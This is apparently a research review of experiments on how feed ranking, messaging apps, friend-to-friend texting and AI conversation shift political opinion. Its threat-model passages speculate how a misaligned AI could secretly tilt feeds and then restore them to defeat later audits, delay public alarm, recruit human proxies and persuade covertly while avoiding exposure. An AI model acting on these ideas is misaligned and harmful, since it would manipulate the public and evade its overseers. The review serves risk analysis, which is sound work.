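After the experiment, people who had switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of their posts coming from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. But this evidence is thin, because the researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed. The 3.7-point rise in the share of people following conservative accounts therefore amounts to about ten people. That rise is also smaller than the shifts in opinion, so new follows may explain only some of those shifts, unless people who already followed conservative accounts added more.

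The study also did not move anyone onto the ranked feed and then off it again. To infer that the effect lasts, the researchers relied on a different group, long-standing users of the ranked feed, whose opinions and follows stayed the same when they left it. These users may have differed from those who began on the chronological feed. Only 24% of participants began there, and they had chosen it, since X shows the ranked feed by default. They were older, more often white and more educated, and they used X more for news. Weighting the groups to match on such traits did not change the results, but it could not correct for personality. Someone who wants control over what they read might both choose the chronological feed and react differently to losing it.

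A lesser weakness is that most participants reported for themselves whether they had kept to their assigned feed, but the researchers could check those who ran the extension, and 89% of them had. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, though the sample was too small to be sure of the difference. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the effect seemed to come from promoting engaging posts, which happened to be conservative, rather than from direct ideological persuasion.

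If the explanation is right, a misaligned AI might need to bias a feed's ranking for only a few weeks, until enough users had followed the accounts it wanted them to see. It could then restore the old ranking. An auditor who inspected the system later would find nothing wrong, and a government order to return to chronological feeds would not undo the effect.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

An operator can also choose which posts to show based on what they express. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X during the 2024 US election campaign. They first reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

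The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For you" feed and sent it to the researchers' server. There, a language model picked out the political posts and checked each one for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The server then sent back a reordered feed. This process delayed the feed by about three seconds the first time someone opened it.

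For the first three days, the extension changed nothing so the researchers could record each person's normal feed. For the next seven days, it altered the treatment groups' feeds. In one experiment with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

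The day after treatment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen more hostile posts rated it 2.48 degrees colder than their own control group did. Both estimates have wide uncertainty ranges, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and from 0.17 to 4.79. The researchers equate each shift with three or more years of the long-term rise in American partisan dislike.

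Participants normally saw about 158 posts a day, roughly 17 of them hostile. The first treatment cut hostile posts by 91%, or about 15 a day, while the second raised them by 23%, or about four a day. The estimates suggest that adding four hostile posts had as large an effect as removing fifteen. They are too imprecise to establish this, but an operator who wanted to stir up hostility might not have to change much of the feed.

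The participants used X on a computer, and the researchers accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. The effect could be smaller on an average user, who sees less politics and mostly reads on a phone.

### What users notice

In Piccardi and colleagues' closing survey, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X. Others guessed changes the researchers had not made. The percentage includes the control groups, whose feeds stayed the same, so it doesn't show how many people failed to notice a real change. On the other hand, participants had more reason to look for changes than ordinary users do. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, they knew the extension would alter their feeds, but not in which direction.

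The company might notice changes to the feed that its users don't. The first version of Piccardi and colleagues' paper reported no significant effect on engagement, but according to The Decoder, the published study found that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. Removing hostility might therefore be easier to detect than adding it.

Users also seem to misjudge what an ordinary ranked feed does. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) audited the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024. Participants answered questions about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed, and the researchers worked out which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For you" feed.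 The study did not test whether the feed changed attitudes.

The researchers measured how well people's own values matched those expressed in posts, using a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is zero when two things are unrelated. The correlation with posts from accounts people followed was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation with posts the algorithm promoted was −0.15, so it tended to promote posts expressing values that the user cared less about. This mismatch was much greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). When the researchers repeated the study, they again found a clear mismatch for Democrats, but a slight match for Republicans.

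Participants thought the algorithm leaned slightly towards their own values, when it actually leaned away from them. The match between their values and what they thought it promoted was slightly positive, at 0.03 for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans. People who misjudge which way an ordinary feed leans are unlikely to detect a small deliberate tilt just by reading.

The researchers suggest that replies are the cause. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts that annoy them. X's ranking gives replies a heavy weight, so arguing with a post may bring more posts like it. Democrats' likes matched their values fairly well (0.25), while their replies did not (−0.07). The researchers had data on only 961 actions by 149 people, and about 7% of those actions were replies. They call for an experiment to test the idea. If they are right, an operator could alter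 the political values in millions of feeds by changing the weight of a reply, even without labeling any post by subject.

An earlier audit of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025), fits this account. The political tweets that engagement ranking selected tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side, and users were less likely to prefer them. But in Twitter's own A/B tests, the ranked feed had made people spend more time on the service. An operator who watches only engagement can therefore miss that users dislike what they are getting.

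### Five altered feeds over six months

The week-long test on X did not show whether a shift in feelings would grow, hold steady or disappear if the altered feed continued. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve society, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these algorithms to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of volunteers in the US. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including a control group of 2,729 with unchanged feeds.

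| What the algorithm did | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|
| Moved constructive posts up | Not significant |
| Moved constructive posts up and toxic posts down | −0.042 s.d. |
| Replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of the two parties | Not significant |
| Replaced political posts with ones that supporters of both parties would probably value | Not significant |
| Added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 s.d. |
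| All five together | −0.027 s.d. |

The estimates for all five pointed towards less dislike. On average, the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.11 degrees in Piccardi's experiment and take it as a sign that the finding replicates. The two figures are less comparable than they look, because Piccardi's covers only feelings towards the other party, whereas part of the change in the six-month experiment came from people cooling towards their own side.

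Three of the ten outcomes the researchers named in advance changed: affective polarisation, time on the platforms and how positively people described their experiences there. They found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. A separate measure of trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

News knowledge did not measurably improve either, even among people whose feeds contained up to 15% added news for months. In Meta's 2020 experiment, by contrast, leaving Facebook made people slightly less informed. Comparing the two results helps in judging whether an AI could delay public alarm through feeds. Knowledge of public events seems to depend only loosely on how much news a feed contains, at least when other media cover the same events widely.

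The changes reduced daily time by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. The increase weakens the idea that any change made for a purpose other than engagement will show up as a loss of engagement, since on X these changes would have looked like a small success.

More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no significant difference between those who left and those who stayed, but people who will keep research software on their computer for months may be unusual in ways that a survey doesn't measure. The extension also could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so even participants who stayed to the end probably saw a mixture of altered and ordinary feeds.

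### What people think everyone else believes

A feed might change people's perception of public opinion more easily than their own opinions. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X whose open design lets outsiders build and run their own feeds. This gave the researchers complete control over the ranking without a browser extension or a company's permission. *Nature* reviewed the plan before they collected the data.

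For the eight weeks around the 2024 US election, participants used feeds that the researchers assigned. One algorithm ranked posts by engagement, as the large platforms do. According to Northwestern University (2026), where Brady works, this algorithm amplified moral outrage and toxic political posts. A redesigned algorithm that showed more diverse posts reduced people's exposure to such content without making Bluesky less enjoyable. It also gave them a more accurate idea of what other users thought and considered acceptable. But participants did not change how they posted, liked or shared.

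A summary on the media researcher Fabio Giglietto's site describes the paper's theory as one of social learning. People learn from a feed what their group considers normal, and a ranking system that favours the most heated posts gives them a false impression of those norms. In the crowd of 100, people stayed silent because they saw too few others speaking, and the Bluesky experiment suggests that a feed can shift beliefs about other people within weeks.

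In the crowd model, people who change their beliefs about others directly change how they act. On Bluesky, people's beliefs changed but their actions did not. Eight weeks may have been too short, or people may not care much about norms when they decide whether to like a post. Deciding whether to warn others of a danger is different, because more is at stake if nobody else joins in.

### Why dislike of the other party moved in some experiments and not others

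Gauthier and colleagues changed opinions on policy and current events but not affective polarisation, while Piccardi and colleagues changed affective polarisation in a week. The most likely reason is that Piccardi and colleagues targeted it, using an extension to move posts that expressed contempt for the other side and then asking people how they felt about that side. X's own algorithm changed many things at once, adding entertainment and activists and removing news. Politically, it mainly added conservative posts, and the opinions that changed were ones on which conservatives had a distinctive message.

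This explanation has a weakness. If engagement ranking also favours hostile posts, as Milli and colleagues found on Twitter, switching it on should have made people dislike the other party more. Perhaps the increase in hostile posts was too small to matter, or the extra entertainment offset it. Gauthier and colleagues did not measure how many hostile posts each feed contained.

The experiments also contradict each other less than they seem to. The X experiment's estimate for party allegiance and affective polarisation has a margin of error of about 0.035 standard deviations, judging by the reported p-value (a measure of how easily chance could produce a result). The pooled effect in the six-month experiment was 0.027. Gauthier and colleagues could have missed an effect of that size, and so could the 2020 experiment on like-minded sources.

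Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and feelings about the parties are too rigid to shift in a few weeks, whereas people may hold their views on a new criminal case or a foreign leader more loosely. An AI with an aim of its own might therefore be unable to turn Democrats into Republicans, but it might not need to if it wanted people to take a particular view of a new law on AI or of an accident that most of them had only just heard about.

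### How long the effects last

Researchers did not survey people again weeks after their feeds had returned to normal, either in the experiments on X or in the six-month one. The best evidence that effects fade comes from Piccardi and colleagues, who also placed short surveys in the feed. While scrolling, people shown fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and those shown more reported about 5 points more. By the day after the experiment, emotions no longer differed significantly. The effect on feelings towards the other party lasted at least until that day, but nobody knows whether it lasted a week.

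For a feed that an AI controls continuously, it matters more whether effects build up. The tilt imagined earlier, of 0.02 standard deviations a month, would reach 0.12 after six months if nothing faded. The five algorithms had an average effect of 0.027 in a study that treated people for up to six months, which is much closer to what we would expect if most of each month's influence wore off. Stray and colleagues think they measured a stable level, because platform companies' experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm.

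They also expect the effect to be larger if a platform applied such a change to everyone. Users who became less hostile would share less hostile posts, and politicians and journalists who depend on the feed would adapt to what it rewarded. Both processes could also spread hostility, or silence on some subject, if an operator rewarded it, so these experiments may understate what control of a whole platform could do.

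A registered experiment may supply some of the missing evidence. Researchers at Cornell Tech, Cornell University and Graze Social plan to run parallel versions of a live news feed, according to the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of planned trials, which gives dates from June 2026 to March 2027. In each version, users' reactions will influence what later users see, so small differences at the start can grow. The experiment is about which publishers gain attention, not what readers believe, but it would show how much an early push to one publisher affects the attention it gets later.

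The effects also depend on ranking systems, which companies keep replacing. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, a commentary in *Science* on Piccardi's method, warns that changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings. X now ranks posts with a model based on Grok, which it did not have in the summer of 2023, so the finding that its feed moved people to the right describes the algorithm it used that summer. The finding that a feed can change opinions without changing party loyalty may hold more widely, but so far it comes from one platform and one country.

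### From a survey answer to an action

Most of these results are survey answers, which are only weakly linked to behaviour. Stray and colleagues acknowledge research that finds little connection between disliking the other party and supporting violence or undemocratic behaviour. Their results fit that research, since feelings towards the parties changed but support for partisan violence did not. Even online actions can mislead, as the "I Voted" clicks in Facebook's 2010 experiment did.

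The clearest change in behaviour in the X experiment was that people followed different accounts, which takes one click but affects what they read afterwards. The researchers did not measure votes. Views on immigration or the Trump investigations could change how someone votes even if their party loyalty stays the same, but a 5-point shift in opinion would probably produce a much smaller shift in votes.

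Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that about 21% of American adults use X. If a change to the feed altered one opinion in 5.5% of them, that would be roughly 1.2% of all adults. This estimate is generous, because the experiment covered active users, and most of the people whose opinions changed already leaned right or had no party. The effect could still matter in a close contest. Laspra also pointed out that journalists and politicians use X heavily and carry what they see there into other media, so a tilt in the feed could reach people who have never used X.

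The experiments showed participants different posts and recorded how they felt about public affairs. They did not test whether an AI could recruit human proxies, because they did not ask anyone to break a rule, keep a secret or give up something of value. A person who has become 2 degrees colder towards the other party is not noticeably more likely to do any of those things for a stranger.

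## Experiments on private messages and AI conversation

People use messaging services to talk to people they know, and these services can now also host an AI that talks to each user one-on-one. Researchers have tested how both kinds of conversation influence people, but nearly always without control of the messaging service.

### What people missed when they used WhatsApp less

Daniels wrote in an older company statement, *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil*, that over 90% of WhatsApp messages in the country were one-to-one and that the typical group had about six people. The items that spread furthest are usually images, videos and audio clips, which don't show who made them.

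*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, by Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, describes an experiment with more than 700 Brazilian messaging app users in the three weeks before the 2022 presidential election. The researchers asked a random subset to turn off automatic media downloads and not to open any images, videos or audio. According to CSMaP's summary, *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps*, their recall of false rumours fell by 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of 100 people, ranked from lowest to highest recall, to about 35th place. Recall of true news also fell, but by much less. On average, these participants were no better at judging whether a rumour was true, and polarisation did not change.

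The average combined opposite changes in two groups. People who used to get political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at spotting false rumours, while people who rarely got any became worse.

*Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (Ventura, 2025) reports a larger experiment covering the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil, which 2,220 people completed. For four weeks, one group limited WhatsApp to five minutes a day and another avoided media on the app. Limiting WhatsApp reduced people's exposure to misinformation, true news and uncivil political talk. It did not improve their judgement of what was true or meaningfully change their policy views or their feelings about parties, leaders and ethnic or religious groups. They felt happier and less anxious, and spent more time offline.

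As in Meta's 2020 experiments, what people heard about changed more than their politics. An operator could make every image and video slower to open without examining any of them. But this would be an imprecise way to delay alarm, because it would affect every subject and let text warnings through. The smaller drop in recall of true news also suggests that people got much of it elsewhere.

### Messages from friends and from strangers

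An operator that wants people to act can write to them itself or prompt them to write to each other. Experiments in the 2018 US midterm elections allow a comparison of the two approaches using official voting records.

The largest experiment tested texts from an organisation. Katherine Haenschen and other researchers ran it with Vote.org, a nonprofit that encourages voting, and it included 7.1 million people. According to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026), the texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. Messages that only urged people to vote early did not raise turnout, because people who would have voted anyway just voted sooner.

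Texts from friends seem to have a much larger effect. Schein, Vafa and colleagues, in *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, studied Outvote, an app for reminding friends to vote. A user picked contacts, and the app opened a ready-made message to each one in turn. It randomly skipped 5% of them, who became the comparison group.

Only 29% of the people the app did not skip received a message, because users often gave up partway down a long list, and 13% of those it skipped received one anyway. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who got a text only because the app had not skipped them. Turnout in this group rose by an estimated 8.3 points, with a range of 1.2 to 15.3. To get a usable estimate, the researchers limited the sample to people near the top of users' lists whose voting records were reliable, so the result may not hold for more distant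 contacts. Columbia News' *Friend-to-Friend Texting Increases Voter Turnout* puts the effect of door-to-door canvassing at about 6 points.

About 98% of the friends' messages used the app's default wording or a minor variant of it. An operator might therefore be able to supply the words and still benefit from the trust between friends. However, these senders had installed an app for this purpose and chosen whom to contact.

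A Texas experiment more closely resembles a prompt from a platform's operator. Vote Rev, a group that asks campaign supporters to mobilise their friends, texted randomly chosen people who had voted early. Nickerson (2019), in *Analysis of Vote Rev mobilization experiment 2018*, found that their roommates became 1.1 percentage points more likely to vote. The effect was more than four times that of Vote.org's direct texts, but it narrowly missed statistical significance, and roommates are easier to nudge than most friends.

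Other evidence on asking people to mobilise their friends is mixed. VoteAmerica, a voter turnout organisation, reports that asking people to get friends and family to vote was among the two most effective messages in one programme of unsolicited texts. It also reports that in a test on Vote.org's own subscribers, four kinds of message raised turnout by 0.24 points on average. An invitation to request information raised it most, by 0.49 points, and a plain link raised it by 0.30. The other two messages asked people to involve their friends, and they averaged only about 0.09 points if the four groups were the same size. But the test appears to count only the subscribers' own votes, so it would miss the votes of any friends they persuaded.

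Prompting users to text their friends would produce more votes than texting the users directly only if enough of them complied. As a rough calculation, texting a million people directly would produce 2,500 votes if it raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. If a friend's text raises turnout by 8.3 points, about 30,000 such texts would produce as many votes, so one in every 33 users would have to send one. At 1.2 points, the bottom of the range, it would take about 208,000 texts, or one from every five users. Nobody has measured how many users of an ordinary messaging service would comply. They would probably be more willing to pass on a reminder to vote than a strange request, and any user who receives a strange request might report it.

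### How far an AI moves people in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion by AI conversation, with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a model argued for it in conversation. The effect averaged 9.4 points across the conditions tested. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, so a built-in assistant may persuade each person more than a broadcast message would.

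The researchers paid participants, which guaranteed the AI an audience. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still keep the fee, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes. This suggests that they found the conversations interesting, but not that they would have started them without pay.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports similar tests around elections in the US, Canada and Poland and a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. Three to five exchanges with an AI shifted candidate preferences by more than political advertising typically does. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, so they might react differently to an assistant that hid its aim.

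Personal tailoring added little. In the study of 19 models, giving the AI information about the person raised the effect by 0.43 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This is evidence against Kastner's suggestion that an AI could gain a great deal by fitting each nudge to a person's emotional triggers. But the models had only a person's starting opinion, reasons and a few demographic facts, which is far less information than an assistant would have after reading years of that person's email.

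Models told to offer facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. More persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people on ten UK policy issues. The debaters in the table had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The coaching let them study the AI that had beaten them and practise against it.

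| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human length and speed | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters. An assistant that users know is an AI can send long replies, but an AI posing as a human contact in a messaging app would have to write like a person and would probably lose this advantage.

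Most of the effect fades. In the study of 19 models, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third lasted more than a month. In the contest with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An assistant could repeat the conversation, but these experiments did not test whether repetition sustains the effect.

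AI conversation can also lead people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, invited UK adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. After talking with an AI for an average of seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from those who did.

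This suggests that an AI looking for human proxies would do better to find sympathisers than to convert opponents. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk. The other behavioural test also involved small stakes. An AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, the AI's persuasion had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

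### Writing tools that change what users post

An operator might also reach people by offering to improve what their friends write. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics, and told them to preserve the original meaning. Software then scored the stance of each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with posts that people had labelled.

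The models still shifted the stance of posts. One of Google's Gemma models made posts more favourable on every topic in the main test except atheism, even though the researchers counted only edits that stayed on the original side. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, reports that several models leaned the same way, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty.

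An operator could also choose which way the edits lean. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added a political viewpoint to the instructions, the edits shifted toward it. They also recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses Grok to add context, and ran it on 78 posts about abortion. More than half of its statements about anti-abortion posts supported the post, compared with 35% for pro-choice posts. The researchers found no significant bias when they removed one line from X's published instructions, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives".

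These measurements concern text. The researchers did not test whether real users would accept the edits or whether readers changed their minds. To estimate how a bias might spread, they used a simulation in which each person repeatedly updates their opinion:

new opinion = s × original opinion + (1 − s) × average opinion that contacts appear to hold

Here s is stubbornness, from 0 to 1, and the AI changes the opinions that contacts appear to hold. In a simplified version, suppose average opinion is 0.5, everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3, and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.8. The first edits move the average post by 0.03. As people respond to the edited posts and write new ones, average opinion eventually rises by about 0.057, nearly twice as much.

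In a simulation on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the shift in opinion reached up to 8.9 times the initial bias when the AI edited the posts of 60% of users. This figure depends on how much people copy their contacts' opinions. At a stubbornness of 0.3, 70% of a person's opinion comes from what others appear to think, and Meta's experiment with like-minded sources gives reason to doubt that people are so easily moved. The simulation shows how a small bias could grow, but the measured edits alone are not enough to show that this would happen.

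Studies of AI help in live conversation found subtler effects. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* describes work by Hohenstein and Jung in which suggested replies changed people's language and increased trust between chat partners. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested AI-suggested wording meant to improve divisive political conversations rather than to win the argument. They found that it improved the conversations without changing anyone's policy positions.

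### What encryption, attention and trust take away

Because encryption keeps the operator out of private messages, an AI trying to persuade someone there would need one of that person's friends to send its argument or accept its edit to a message. It also could not search those chats for people open to persuasion, or check afterwards whether they repeated its argument. An AI assistant avoids these limits only in the conversations that users choose to have with it.

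Getting users' attention may be the larger obstacle. If 1% of users had a conversation that moved them by 10 points, average opinion would rise by 0.1 points. If 40% of the effect remained a month later, the rise would then be about 0.04 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot with features similar to ChatGPT's and recruited 3,160 US voters to use it, to see how often an assistant would have a chance to persuade its users (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

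After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot in one group to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Over the next eight weeks, this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. People in another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. The secret arguments shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

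The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, and mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had picked a subject that comes up easily and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, two-thirds of its users had never seen the argument. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of users still never saw it. An AI that controlled a messaging app could prompt users in the same way, which might help it more than better arguments would.

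The argument came up rarely, but that explains only part of the weak result. Among people who encountered the argument because of the secret instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the argument heard it more than twice as often as others, but their views shifted no more, and weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up. A passing mention may be too weak to persuade people, since the covert chatbot typically wrote 54 words on basic income per relevant conversation, compared with 212 for the open one.

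This is the closest test so far of Barnes's idea that people will come to rely on a trusted assistant's opinions. The opinions of users who trusted the chatbot beforehand seemed to shift more, by 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021 for other users, but the difference could be due to chance. Three months with an experimental chatbot may also build less trust than years with a good one, and nobody had trained this one to persuade or instructed it to form an emotional bond.

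Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely than others to say that their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. They were slightly less willing to keep using it after the study, though they had not used it any less during the eight weeks. Such suspicion can weaken later arguments. In an experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased.

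Velez and colleagues argue that the risk of losing customers would deter a company from covert persuasion. A misaligned AI might not care about losing customers, but it would have reason to avoid exposure. In their experiment, open persuasion was about ten times as effective as covert persuasion, but it also increased people's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them by about twelve times as much.

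## Owners who tilt what people see, and the effect on elections

Most of the persuasion experiments followed paid volunteers for weeks or months. Elections involve whole countries, and some feed owners have openly taken sides in them. These owners resemble the AI in the argument more closely than researchers do, because they control the ranking system and want a particular result.

Researchers cannot randomly assign owners to platforms, so they rely on observation. In audits, they record what a feed shows to different users. In natural experiments, they find cases where chance gave some places more exposure to a medium than others, then compare how those places voted.

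### Twitter's study of its own ranking

The strongest evidence of a political tilt in a large feed came from Twitter itself. When the company introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on a chronological one. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They counted how many people in each group saw tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. An amplification of 0% means a party's tweets reached the same share of both groups, and 100% means they reached twice as large a share of the ranked-feed group.

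In six of the seven countries, ranking helped the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Germany, the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%. In Britain, the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%.

The pattern disappeared when the researchers looked at politicians individually, because a party's reach also depends on how much its members' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians each reach 100 people on chronological feeds, with no overlap, and 200 people each on ranked feeds. If their ranked audiences don't overlap either, the party's reach doubles from 200 to 400. If both reach the same 200 people, the party's reach stays at 200, although each politician's reach has doubled.

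Huszár and colleagues found no sign that ranking favoured the extremes. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less from it than moderate parties in the same country. They did not establish why the right gained more, but suggested it may be because parties use Twitter differently. Their data are from more than two years before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, so a rightward tilt since then is not by itself evidence that he caused it.

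### The jump in Musk's reach in July 2024

Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared the public view, repost and like counts on Musk's posts with those of other prominent political accounts from January to late October. After mid-July, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, compared with 57% for the other accounts, so his views grew by about half relative to theirs.

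*New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) describes how the researchers used a statistical test to find the date when Musk's figures departed most sharply from their earlier average. They then compared the change in his figures after that date with the change in the other accounts' figures, which removes any rise that all the accounts shared. By this measure, Musk gained about 6.4 million extra views.

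The comparison assumes that interest in Musk would have grown only as much as interest in the others if the ranking had not changed. But he had just made news by endorsing a candidate who had survived an assassination attempt. Choosing the date by searching for the sharpest break in Musk's own figures also tends to exaggerate the jump.

The evidence of a wider party tilt was weaker. A second comparison covered five popular accounts from each party. The Republican accounts already had more views before the endorsement and gained further views afterwards, but the two groups did not differ significantly in reposts.

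Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that nobody outside the company can tell whether X changed its ranking, but they had some reason to suspect it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that Musk's account was by far the most amplified in early 2023, around the time the company reportedly boosted his posts, which he denied.

### Fake users on X

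Researchers outside a platform cannot set aside 1% of its users as a comparison group, so they often use sock puppets, accounts they control and set up to resemble a certain kind of user. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit of Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections, used sock puppets because they let researchers hold other features of a user constant. But sock puppets lack the habits from which a ranking system learns what a real person wants.

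For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 sock puppet accounts on X for six weeks around the 2024 US election and collected 9.79 million posts. A quarter of the accounts followed left-leaning media and politicians, a quarter followed right-leaning ones, a quarter followed a balanced mixture and a quarter followed nobody. None of them liked, clicked on or replied to anything. The researchers gave more weight to posts near the top of the feed because people are more likely to see them.

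For the accounts that followed nobody, right-leaning users supplied 31% of the exposure from the 100 most recommended accounts, and left-leaning users 21%. Balanced accounts received a roughly even mix, and partisan accounts mostly received content from their own side. So X leaned right for new users, but not for those who followed both sides. Ye and colleagues also cite earlier audits of X and YouTube in which recommendations drew partisan users towards the centre.

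Before Germany's 2025 federal election, X showed an unbalanced feed to accounts that followed a balanced set of politicians. For *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) used two fake accounts that followed the same 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. Every half hour for four weeks, the researchers saved the first 35 posts in each feed. The table compares how much politicians from five of the parties posted with how often their posts appeared.

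| Party | Share of politicians' posts on X | Share of politicians' appearances in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 15.2% | 37.9% |
| BSW (left-wing populist) | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| CDU (centre right) | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% |
| SPD (centre left) | 12.5% | 1% |

Musk had publicly backed the AfD since 20 December 2024, and he appeared more often than any other user in the two feeds. But AfD posts also drew more likes and reposts than other parties' posts, and X's ranking favors posts that get more engagement. After Musk's endorsement, engagement with posts by the AfD's leader, Alice Weidel, rose sharply. An owner with a huge following can therefore tilt a feed by posting, without changing the ranking system.

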